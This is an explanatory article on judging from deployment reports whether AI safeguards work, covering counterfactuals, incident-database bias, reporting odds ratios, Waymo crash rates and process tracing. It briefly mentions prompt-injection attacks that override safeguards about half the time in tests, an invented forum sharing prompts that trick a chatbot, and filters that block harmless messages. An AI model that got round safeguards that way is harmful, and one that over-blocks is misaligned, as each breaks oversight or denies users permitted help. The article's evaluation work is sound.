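# Combining Deployment Reports to Find Out Whether AI Safeguards Work

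## What counts as a safeguard, and what evidence do deployments leave?

An AI safeguard is a measure added to an AI system, or to how people use it, to prevent, detect or limit harm. Hospitals, banks, public agencies, software teams and chatbot providers all use safeguards, often several at once. Outsiders learn about them through deployment reports, which are accounts of how a safeguard or an AI system behaved in real use, including failures, successes and near misses. These reports have little in common. A hospital may describe one wrong prescription in great detail, while a chatbot provider may publish a single percentage for millions of conversations. Anyone who wants to know whether human review of AI output prevents harm has to combine such reports, and the first difficulty is working out what "prevents" means.

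Safeguards take several forms, as these invented but ordinary examples show. A chatbot provider uses a filter, a second program that checks every reply and holds back any that explains how to make explosives. A hospital requires human approval, so medication orders drafted by its AI system take effect only after a pharmacist signs them. A software team limits the access of its coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision, by giving it a copy of the project to work on and no password to the live customer database. A benefits office's chatbot shows users a warning that its answers may be wrong, next to an official's phone number. A bank adopts an organisational rule that an outside auditor must examine a sample of its AI system's loan decisions every quarter.

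The filter and the access limit operate automatically, while the approval step and the warning depend on a person reading something and acting on it. The audit comes too late for most of the loan applicants in the sample, though it may protect later ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines a safeguard as a protective measure "intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". Because this definition depends on intent, a measure can be a safeguard without preventing any harm. The pharmacist's signature, for example, is a safeguard even if the pharmacist signs everything unread.

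### What "this safeguard works" asserts

To say that a safeguard works is to compare what happened with something nobody saw. The hospital may know how many wrong doses reached patients while the pharmacist was checking. It cannot know how many would have reached them in the same weeks, on the same wards, without the check. That missing number belongs to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same setting without the safeguard. The effect is the difference:

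effect = harm with the safeguard − harm in the same setting without it

A negative result means the safeguard reduced the harm, and zero means it made no difference. A positive result means it increased the harm, which could happen if doctors read the AI system's drafts less carefully because they know a pharmacist will check them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the same definition for trials of AI systems and lists what researchers must state before they collect data: the population, the treatment, the comparator, the outcome and any conditions they will hold fixed. For the pharmacist, a full claim would be roughly that, among medication orders the AI system drafts on general wards, requiring a pharmacist's signature leads to fewer wrong doses reaching patients than sending the orders straight to the nurse. If the claim is vaguer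 than that, researchers can look at the results and then choose the version that came out well.

The word "requiring" is deliberate, because the guidelines separate the effect of assigning people to a treatment (the intent-to-treat effect) from the effect among those who comply. If half the pharmacists sign without reading, the signing rule will probably have a smaller effect than a careful check. Either effect could reasonably answer "does pharmacist review work?", but a hospital deciding whether to impose the rule needs the effect of the rule, because some of its pharmacists will sign without reading too.

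The claim also has to name a harm. A filter that stops instructions for explosives may do nothing about bad medical advice, and it may create a harm of its own. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes safety filters that search for a term such as "self-harm" without regard to context. These filters block both public health campaigns and messages from people in crisis, and someone who counts only blocked messages will score both as successes.

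The claim also has to name a context. This is already standard for a safety case, the documented argument that engineers in aviation or nuclear power make before a system goes into service. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. But showing that a system is safe in some context doesn't show that its safeguard works there. A chatbot that nobody tries to misuse is safe with or without its filter. Lee and colleagues also observe that arguments about AI risk often amount to showing that a system is no worse than some baseline, such as the human process it replaces. That can be a sensible basis for approving a system, but it doesn't isolate the safeguard's effect, since the old process differs from the new one in many other ways.

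### Confounding, mechanism and context

Suppose people swim 100,000 times in a summer at each of two beaches. One has a dangerous current, so the council posts lifeguards there, and three people drown. The other is in a sheltered bay and has no lifeguards, and one person drowns. If we compare only the death rates, the beach with lifeguards looks three times as deadly.

A beach with lifeguards can have more drownings than a sheltered bay without them, because the current that led the council to send lifeguards also endangers swimmers. This is an example of confounding, the distortion that arises when some factor influences both where a safeguard is present and how much harm occurs. The right comparison is with the same beach in the same summer without lifeguards. If three people drowned there but nine would have drowned without lifeguards, the lifeguards saved six, regardless of how many drowned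 in the bay.

A mechanism is the process by which a safeguard produces its effect. A lifeguard's main mechanism is seeing a swimmer in difficulty and reaching them in time. A lifeguard may also prevent the need for rescue by waving people out of the current. Context means the conditions that determine whether a mechanism operates, such as fog or a stretch of beach too long for one person to watch. In thick fog, the safeguard is still in place, but its main mechanism doesn't operate because the lifeguard can't see the swimmers.

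The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. The most capable models therefore got the strongest safeguards. If a researcher later found more attempted misuse of those models than of weaker, less protected ones, the researcher could conclude very little about the safeguards, because the models also differ in capability.

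Mechanism and context carry over just as directly. The pharmacist's check works if the pharmacist notices a wrong dose and has the authority to stop it. Reviewers often trust an AI system more than they should, a tendency known as automation bias, and some decisions come too fast for any person to check. Bengio and colleagues list both as limits on human oversight in their 2026 report. Context matters too, because the same rule would probably have different effects for a pharmacist with ten orders an hour and one with two hundred.

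### What each kind of evidence can answer

Schwartz and Waters sort evidence about AI into three layers. Abstract knowledge concerns what a model can do in principle, contextual knowledge concerns what happened in a particular setting, and systematic knowledge concerns effects that build up across organisations and over time. They compare the layers to clinical laboratory results, medical case reports and epidemiological surveillance. The table applies the scheme to the invented hospital.

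| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | What it could answer about the pharmacist's check |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Benchmarks, laboratory tests, automated attacks on a model | Does the AI system draft correct doses for a standard set of test patients? |
| Contextual | Pilots, audits, user research, incident reports, red-teaming (people trying to make the system fail) | What went wrong, or nearly did, on this ward? Did staff follow the rule? |
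| Systematic | Monitoring across many sites, field studies that run for a long time | At which hospitals, and under what workload, do wrong doses keep getting through? |

Schwartz and Waters illustrate the difference with a field study of generative AI at work. Researchers who watched the staff found people handling several AI-assisted tasks at once, taking on wider jobs and working in a more fragmented way, whereas an organisation that had seen only test scores might have expected them to save time. A manager at that workplace could act on this contextual knowledge, but finding out whether other workplaces follow the same pattern is a task for the systematic layer.

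The layers run from artificial and narrow to realistic and broad, but in one respect the more artificial layers tend to give stronger evidence about cause. In a laboratory, a tester can send the same thousand prompts to a chatbot with the filter on and again with it off. This is about as close as anyone can get to seeing what would have happened without the filter, though the tester should repeat the runs because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. However, the prompts are the tester's own, and real users phrase things differently, while determined attackers adapt to whatever blocks them.

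An incident report comes from real use, such as in a hospital ward or a bank, and may record exactly how an error got past a reviewer, but it can't show what would have happened without the safeguard. Incident logs also lag behind events and miss many of them. An audit mainly establishes whether an organisation follows a rule, so an organisation can pass perfectly even if the rule achieves nothing.

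Monitoring across sites covers many contexts, which no single report can do, but differences in outcomes between sites may not be due to the safeguard. The hospitals that adopt a safeguard first may be the ones with the most staff, or the ones that have just had an accident. A small pilot in which one hospital randomly chooses which wards get a safeguard, such as a pharmacist, could provide better evidence about cause than a dashboard covering fifty hospitals, though it would provide less evidence about the other forty-nine.

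Systematic evidence is also the scarcest layer. Schwartz and Waters wrote their paper to present FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that aims to produce such evidence. FRAME plans to have large panels of remote participants work through realistic scenarios in a controlled environment, with substitutes for dangerous tasks. This should allow comparison across many users, but the conditions would still differ from those of routine work on a hospital ward.

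### How thin the evidence is

The clearest count comes from a review of "vibe coding", a way of making software in which a person describes what they want in plain language and an AI model writes and revises the code, often without anyone reading it line by line. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) covers 266 sources on the practice and related work, published between January 2022 and September 2026. Of these, 76 were peer-reviewed and 190 were "grey" literature such as preprints, industry reports and blogs. In the review, "safeguard" has a slightly narrower meaning than the definition above: a technical or process control on generated code, such as a test suite.

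They found 167 sources that report safeguards. After leaving out 16 that deal only with AI-assisted programming in general, they recorded whether each source recommends, describes using or evaluates each safeguard it reports. Sixty-four sources only recommend safeguards, another 40 only describe using them, and 32 evaluate at least one. Those 32 sources contain 38 evaluations in total.

| Safeguard | Sources reporting it | Evaluations | Beneficial | Mixed | Limiting | No separate result |
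|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation and testing of the code | 120 | 22 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Human review | 115 | 15 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Tracking where code came from | 25 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Guidance on when to avoid the practice | 20 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Sandboxing (running code in a closed environment) | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 167 | 38 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

(A source can report several safeguards, so the rows of the second column add up to more than 167.)

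"Limiting" means that the safeguard failed or left the problem in place. In one of the four cases, an automated code checker missed a flaw, and in another, the code passed its functional tests but still had security holes. A third source found that a single security scanner gave misleading results, and a fourth found that AI-generated tests made repairs to faulty code worse.

The tally of sixteen benefits and four failures is a poor guide to how well safeguards work, for reasons that Siddeeq and colleagues largely give themselves. Several of the beneficial results come from evaluations of a whole tool, which cannot separate the safeguard's contribution from that of the tool's other parts. Thirty of the 38 evaluations come from the grey literature, many of them in reports on a tool or system, and people presenting a new tool have some reason to report that it helps. Ten give no separate result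 for the safeguard. Safeguards are also easier to test in software, where a team can run the same code with and without a check with little effort. Hospitals and banks can rarely do that, so their evidence is unlikely to be much better.

The evidence on AI in general is similar. In their 2026 report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues describe content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though open to some attacks, and human oversight as essential in some safety-critical uses. But they also say that limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across diverse real-world uses is a key challenge for policymakers. These statements are compatible because a filter can do well wherever researchers have tested it while nobody knows how much harm it prevents at a particular bank. Developers also differ widely in how much they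 disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, and the report links better assessment to wider access to data on real deployments.

In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to the pace of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data before the system changes again. In their conclusion, they trace the uncertainty to a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods. The firm numbers they report come from tests. For example, attackers who try to give a model hidden instructions that override its safeguards still succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts. This figure is useful to anyone choosing a model, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks occur in a real deployment or how many of them end in harm.

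The update also reports that developers increasingly rely on "defence in depth", which means layering several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. This makes systems safer but the safeguards harder to study. Suppose a provider trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters both what users type and what the model replies, and monitors accounts. If a year then passes without a serious incident, researchers cannot tell from that record alone which layer was responsible, or whether anyone attempted anything serious.

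Few deployment reports contain a comparison, and they come from settings that differ in ways likely to matter. Researchers have three established methods for drawing conclusions from such a collection. In a meta-analysis, they convert each report's result into a common measure of effect, average the results with more weight on the more precise ones, and estimate how much the effect varies between deployments. In a realist synthesis, they use the reports to build and test explanations of which mechanism a safeguard triggers, in which context, and with what outcome. In case-based reasoning, they start from a new deployment, look for past cases that resemble it in the respects that matter, and work out how far the lessons from those cases apply.

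## Why does counting incidents not show whether a safeguard works?

The simplest way to combine deployment reports is to count the harmful ones. If hospitals where a pharmacist checks the AI system's orders report fewer wrong doses than other hospitals, the check seems to work. If reports of dangerous chatbot replies keep rising after providers install filters, the filters seem to fail. Neither conclusion follows, because the number of reports is a product of three quantities:

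reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone notices and reports

Exposure is the number of uses or opportunities for harm, such as medication orders or conversations. People install a safeguard to lower the harm per unit of exposure, but a count can also change because of the other two quantities. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about raw incident counts from any source.

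### The missing denominator

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined four years of incidents at Microsoft, which runs large AI models for other companies over the internet. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, incidents rose to nearly ten times their level in the GPT-3.5 period. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the millions of users the models attracted. They may well be right, but the incident count can't confirm it because it doesn't measure how much use grew. Each use became about half as likely to end in an incident if use grew twentyfold, but about twice as likely if use grew only fivefold.

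Analysts turn a count into a rate by dividing it by the exposure, so they must first choose a unit of exposure. Suppose the invented hospital's AI system starts splitting each prescription into several orders. Wrong doses per order will fall even if wrong doses per patient stay the same. Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask analysts to fix the unit in advance with a question like "among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many harms occur per period?" In their example, the subjects are conversations in which US users seek a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harm is a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

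They then searched the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built mainly from news reports. For 2024 they found two entries that fit, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimate represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms because a few entries combine many cases. The number of entries rose sixfold, while estimated harms rose at least five-thousandfold. Neither count includes the conversations that went well, so neither can be used to calculate the risk of harm per conversation.

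Most deployers don't publish how much people use their systems, so researchers have to use substitutes. In a study of fraud with deepfakes (fake audio or video of real people), *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated exposure from the "stars" that developers had given to eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving a star's weight every 24 months. Stars show that developers took an interest in a program but don't measure how many fraudulent calls people made with it. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate if experts can't narrow the plausible range to within a factor of 100.

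### Databases of failures

When a filter stops instructions for explosives, journalists usually have nothing to report. Incident databases therefore contain many safeguard failures and very few successes. If every chatbot in a country had a filter, every dangerous reply in the database would have got past a filter, no matter how many others the filters had stopped.

Records of near misses would help. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists stop 40 wrong doses and miss 10. From a log of both, we could calculate that they caught 80% of the known errors, whereas a list of injuries would include at most the 10 they missed. Aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

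The failures that reach a database aren't a representative sample of all failures either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, says such databases also over-represent sudden, shocking events and those that reach court. Slower harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report. A safeguard that stopped shocking replies but did nothing about dependence would therefore look more effective in these data than it is.

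Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, points out that a surge of public interest brings more reports, while incidents that become routine may get less coverage. Companies may also have reasons not to disclose incidents.

These databases often mention what a company did after an incident, so they might help identify safeguards that work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from AIID and two similar collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, with one news article per entry. They had a language model list the actions each article reported, such as suspending a feature, paying compensation or opening an investigation. The model found actions in 6,902 entries. The researchers lost nine of these to a formatting fault, and the model sorted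 the other 6,893 into 32 types of response. Investigations were the most common type in all three collections.

The lists summarize the articles fairly accurately. A second model compared a sample of 375 extracted actions with their sources and judged 87% of them faithful. But Popchanovska and colleagues state that their taxonomy records which responses the sources report, "not whether those responses reduced harm, prevented recurrence, or improved recovery", and that it "does not verify that an action was carried out". In one of their cases, the technology site CNET told its staff that it would stop using AI to write articles after many of those articles turned out to contain errors, but a month later it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

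The 2,803 entries with no reported action are just as hard to interpret. Lawsuits and fines make the news, but engineers often fix a model without telling anyone outside the company, so the company may have done nothing or it may have done something the journalist never heard about. To find out whether suspending a feature prevents a repeat, researchers would have to compare what happened afterwards where companies suspended the feature and where they didn't. Popchanovska and colleagues leave the link between responses and later outcomes for future work.

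### How a useful filter can look useless

Even complete data on exposure wouldn't show whether a safeguard works, because the safeguard can change how much of the harm people notice. In an invented example, 1,000 organisations run similar chatbots for a year, 900 with a filter against dangerous instructions and 100 without one. The two groups are otherwise alike, so there is no confounding. Serious harm from dangerous instructions occurs in 10% of deployments without the filter and 2.5% of those with it.

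The filter also logs suspicious conversations, which staff read. Staff with this log notice 80% of the harms that get past the filter, while staff without a log notice only 20%. Both groups report every harm they notice.

| Invented example | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 900 | 100 |
| True harm rate | 2.5% | 10% |
| Deployments with harm (on average) | 22.5 | 10 |
| Share of harms noticed | 80% | 20% |
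| Reports | 18 | 2 |
| Reported harm rate | 2% | 2% |

The filter prevents three quarters of the harm, yet deployments with and without it have the same reported incident rate. An analyst who knows the number of deployments will conclude that the filter does nothing. An analyst who has only the reports may conclude that the filter increases harm, since 18 of the 20 reports come from deployments with a filter.

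The size of the error follows from a simple rule:

reported rate ratio = true rate ratio × detection ratio

Here the true ratio is 2.5% ÷ 10% = 0.25 and the detection ratio is 80% ÷ 20% = 4. Their product is 1, so the filter appears to have no effect. If staff without a log noticed only 10% of harms, the detection ratio would be 8, and the filter would appear to double the harm.

Comparing the same deployments before and after the change has the same problem. If all 1,000 start without a filter, 100 suffer harm and staff report 20 cases. After they all add the filter, 25 suffer harm and staff again report 20. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers partly because a steady reporting bias largely cancels out between periods. That is reasonable as long as the detection rate stays the same, but a new safeguard may well change it.

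They also treat a fall in harm per unit of exposure, while exposure grows, as a sign that existing safeguards are working. In the invented example, the reports would not show such a fall even though the filter works well. A company that dismissed half its monitoring staff might report a falling rate without preventing any harm.

The detection rates in the example are invented, but detection also varies in practice. Chen and colleagues found that people such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents, and automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Many of the AI monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of service, which measure error rates or response times. The monitors are less suited to catching bad answers from a model that is running normally, and users often had to report those themselves.

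This is weaker evidence about safeguards than it may appear. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, about half were slow or degraded service and over a third were failed deployments, such as a customer's model not starting up. Faulty content filters accounted for 3.8%. The 38.3% is also a share of detected incidents only, and nobody knows how many were missed by both people and monitors. Still, if Microsoft installed a monitor that recognised bad answers, its incident count would probably rise even if the models didn't change. Some of the increase would be false alarms, which made up 11.0% of the AI incidents that monitors raised and 6.6% of those that people raised.

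Other safeguards can affect detection too. The benefits office's warning from the previous section puts an official's phone number next to the chatbot's answers, which gives people somewhere to complain. A safeguard can also make harm harder to spot, for example if a filter blocks all the crude misuse and staff stop reading transcripts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists investment in detection as a source of bias in the incident data that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, because a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it.

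An analyst who doesn't know the detection rates can still work out how much they might matter. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests a method from the economist Charles Manski, which gives a range of possible true values instead of a single estimate. The range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose the analyst in the example knows only that staff in each group notice between 20% and 80% of harms. Equal reported rates could then mean that the filter cuts harm by three quarters, quadruples it, or has any effect in between.

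### The reporting odds ratio

Drug-safety agencies have the same problem. Doctors, manufacturers and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many people took each drug. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains that such reports can't give the true incidence of a side effect. Instead, analysts compare the reports about one drug with the reports about all other drugs. If muscle damage, for example, makes up a much larger share of the first group, the drug deserves a closer look.

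A common measure of this is the reporting odds ratio. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) traces its use in drug safety to Rothman and colleagues. The ratio needs only four counts, and the invented chatbots can provide them if staff also report wrong prices, a second problem that the filter does nothing to prevent. Suppose wrong prices cause trouble in 10% of deployments in both groups. Suppose also that the log covers whole conversations, so staff notice 80% of these cases with the filter and 20% without it.

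| Invented reports | Dangerous instructions | Wrong prices |
|---|---|---|
| With filter | a = 18 | b = 72 |
| Without filter | c = 2 | d = 2 |

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (18 ÷ 72) ÷ (2 ÷ 2) = 0.25

This is exactly the filter's true effect, and the calculation didn't use the number of deployments. The better detection and larger number of deployments in the first row each multiply a and b by the same amount, so both cancel out.

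With so few reports the estimate is very uncertain. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of a severe form of muscle breakdown, gives the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval:

exp(ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

For the chatbots, the interval runs from 0.03 to 1.9. It includes 1, the value at which the filter makes no difference to the mix of reports. Ten times as many reports in every cell would narrow the interval to between 0.13 and 0.47.

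The larger weakness is that the result depends on wrong prices being a fair basis for comparison, and more reports wouldn't fix that. In every row of the next table, the filter prevents three quarters of the harm from dangerous instructions, and a, c and d stay at 18, 2 and 2. Only the number of other reports from deployments with the filter changes.

| What else is true (invented) | b | Reporting odds ratio |
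|---|---|---|
| The log helps staff notice both problems equally | 72 | 0.25 |
| The log covers only dangerous instructions, so staff notice 20% of wrong prices in both groups | 18 | 1 |
| The filter also prevents three quarters of wrong prices | 18 | 1 |
| The filter blocks harmless questions, which brings in 72 extra complaints | 144 | 0.125 |

In the last row, the filter looks twice as protective as it is because the people it annoys file complaints, which make dangerous instructions a smaller share of all reports. An analyst who has only the reports can't tell which row describes the real situation.

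For this reason, drug-safety researchers use the ratio to find associations that deserve investigation, called signals, and not to measure the size of an effect. In the muscle-breakdown study, a drug counted as a signal only if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 1, it had more than 100 reports of the condition, and it passed a strict significance test. These rules reduce the risk that a signal is due to chance, but they don't correct for doctors reporting a side effect more often for one drug because they have just read about it. They also can't show how many patients the drug harmed.

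The ratio could be an easy way to decide which AI safeguards to investigate. If reports of dangerous instructions were unusually common among users of one filter, its provider would have good reason to examine the logs, though the reports might be common because the filter is better than its rivals at exposing harm.

### Driverless cars, where the miles are known

Driverless cars are unusual because researchers can estimate both the exposure and the reporting gap. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and the robotaxi company Waymo also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 fewer crashes over that distance.

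Waymo had to do more than divide by miles. It limited the human figures to the kinds of road its cars use and gave more weight to the parts of each city where they drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raised the human rate to account for unreported crashes. Driverless car companies report nearly every bump, while US road-safety officials estimate that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo could make the correction because officials had estimated the reporting gap, but nobody has a comparable figure for most AI safeguards.

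Waymo has an interest in the result, but a separate study supports it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, a period in which Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Overall, they had 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police.

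The IIHS data also show why crash counts need to be compared with miles driven. After removing duplicates and events that weren't really crashes on public roads, the researchers judged that 89 crashes involving Waymo cars would have been worth reporting to the police, compared with 50 for its competitor Cruise and 10 for another, Zoox. Waymo's higher count doesn't mean its cars were the most dangerous of the three. Cruise and Zoox had not released comparable mileage, so nobody can say whether their cars crashed more or less often per mile than Waymo's.

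Even after accounting for miles driven, comparing Waymo with human drivers measures a whole system. Waymo's cars combine sensors, driving software, a policy of keeping to the speed limit, and remote staff who give guidance in confusing situations. The analysis also pools many versions of the software, and the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance study that Waymo cites suggests the age of the cars matters little, since Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest models.

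None of these figures measures the effect of a single safeguard. For example, the 82% doesn't show how many more people would be hurt if Waymo withdrew its remote staff.

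## What can a single report show about cause?

A detailed report on a single incident may record what happened minute by minute, and an investigator can sometimes use that record to work out whether a safeguard changed the outcome. Unlike Waymo's mileage data, such a report doesn't give a rate.

Political scientists use a similar method, called process tracing, to explain a single war or election. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The investigator lists the explanations that could account for an outcome, works out which traces each would have left in the case, and looks for them. A trace is useful if it is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

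### Two tests of a filter

In an invented case, a chatbot provider's staff read the same number of randomly chosen conversations each month and count the replies that give working instructions for explosives. They find 40 in April. On 1 May the provider adds a filter without announcing it, and the staff find 10 that month. They read just as carefully in both months, so a change in detection can't explain the fall. But an online forum where members swapped prompts for tricking the chatbot into answering also closed in the first days of May. The filter may have caused most of the fall, or something else may have, most likely the forum's closure.

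If the filter was responsible, people kept sending the trick prompts and the chatbot kept writing dangerous replies, which the filter blocked. If the closure was responsible, most of the prompts stopped arriving. The filter's log should help show which happened.

Suppose the investigator starts with a probability of 0.5 that the filter caused most of the fall. The May log turns out to contain dozens of blocked replies with working instructions, written in answer to the same prompts that had succeeded in April. The investigator judges that the chance of finding this is 0.8 if the filter caused the fall and 0.1 if it didn't. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives:

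probability that the filter caused the fall = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

This is a smoking-gun test. Passing it strongly supports an explanation, but failing it does not rule the explanation out, since a suspect found without a smoking gun may still have fired the shot.

A hoop test works the other way round. An explanation must jump through the hoop to stay in contention, so failure nearly rules it out, while success adds little. Suppose that the log is complete but shows no blocked replies at all in May. The investigator would have expected some with a probability of 0.95 if the filter caused the fall. The probability is still 0.6 if it didn't, because most filters block something, even if only chemistry homework. The chances of an empty log are therefore 0.05 and 0.4:

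probability that the filter caused the fall = (0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.11

| Trace (invented) | Chance if the filter caused the fall | Chance if it didn't | Probability after finding the trace | Probability after finding it absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked replies to April's prompts | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Any blocked replies | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Collier adds two more tests. A straw in the wind shifts the probability slightly in either direction, while a doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Collier warns against treating the four types as rigid categories, and the first row of the table shows why. Failing a smoking-gun test should weaken an explanation only slightly, but here it lowers the probability to 0.18, so the test is also close to doubly decisive. A user's public complaint that the chatbot now starts an answer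 and then deletes it would be a purer smoking gun. If the chance of finding such a complaint is 0.2 when the explanation is true and 0.025 when it is false, finding one also raises the probability to 0.89. Not finding one lowers it only to 0.45, because few people who want explosives complain in public.

The result depends on the investigator's judgement of these chances. A sceptic might think that people who had saved the forum's prompts would keep trying them, and so give the log a 0.4 probability of looking like this even if the closure had caused most of the fall. The result would then be 0.67. Writing the numbers down at least lets the investigator and the sceptic see where they disagree. They could then look for more evidence on that point, such as whether the prompts kept arriving at other chatbots.

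Collier illustrates the same dependence on judgement with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer dies while carrying a surgical knife. The knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if it is extraordinary for a trainer to own one, but a straw in the wind if it is only a little odd.

An investigator also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Any log that contains blocked replies to April's prompts contains blocked replies, so passing the hoop test adds nothing once the investigator has found the smoking gun. The explanations may overlap too, as Collier notes in a 2019 addendum to the article. The filter and the closure could each have stopped some of the dangerous replies, so the example asks what caused *most* of the fall.

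Finally, a missing log is different from an empty one. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for people who evaluate education programmes, tells researchers to distinguish unavailable evidence from evidence that contradicts a hypothesis. If the provider deletes all its logs after 30 days, their absence is equally likely under both explanations, so the probability stays at 0.5. The filter hasn't failed a hoop test, but the investigator can no longer use the logs to raise the probability to 0.89.

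### How medicine judges a single reaction

Drug-safety assessors have been judging single reports for decades. For example, a patient may develop a rash after taking a drug, but an infection or another drug could also have caused it. Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, name four basic criteria: whether the timing fits, what happened when the patient stopped the drug, what happened when the patient took it again, and whether anything else could explain the event.

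The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* describes one common way to assess cause in a single report. Assessors place each report in a category such as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely", or set it aside for lack of information. A report is at best "possible" if another disease or drug explains the event equally well. Very few reports qualify as "certain".

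Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, replaced the overall judgement with a score. Their scale has ten questions, and "don't know" always scores zero. This is how it would work for an invented rash:

| Question | Yes | No | Invented rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
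| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could other causes have produced it? | −1 | +2 | +2 (none found) |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Four questions on placebo, blood levels, dose and earlier reactions | | | 0 (not known) |
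| Total | | | 7 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The rash is therefore a probable reaction. If it had returned on re-exposure, the total would be 9 and the reaction definite. If the patient had also had an infection that causes rashes, the total would drop to 4, even though the rash itself was the same. A doctor who never looked for an infection should answer "don't know", which gives a total of 5.

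To test the scale, Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 published cases. Any two raters agreed on 41% to 57% of the cases when they used only the usual definitions of the categories, and on 83% to 92% when they used the scale. They disagreed most about whether other causes could have produced the reaction, which is also likely to be the hardest question about an AI safeguard.

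Other raters have not always agreed as often when using scored or stepwise forms. LiverTox, a reference on drugs and liver damage from the US National Institutes of Health, cites a study in which two reviewers used Naranjo's scale on 225 suspected liver cases and agreed on only 45%, compared with 72% when they used a scale designed for liver injury. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) gave 48 hospital cases to four experienced raters. Pairs of raters agreed on 34 cases with the looser WHO-UMC categories, but on only 22 with a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions.

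LiverTox explains that Naranjo's scale leaves out details that matter for the liver, such as a specific time to onset and a list of diagnoses to exclude. A single scale for all AI safeguards would probably have the same weakness, because a wrong dose and a leaked password share few possible causes.

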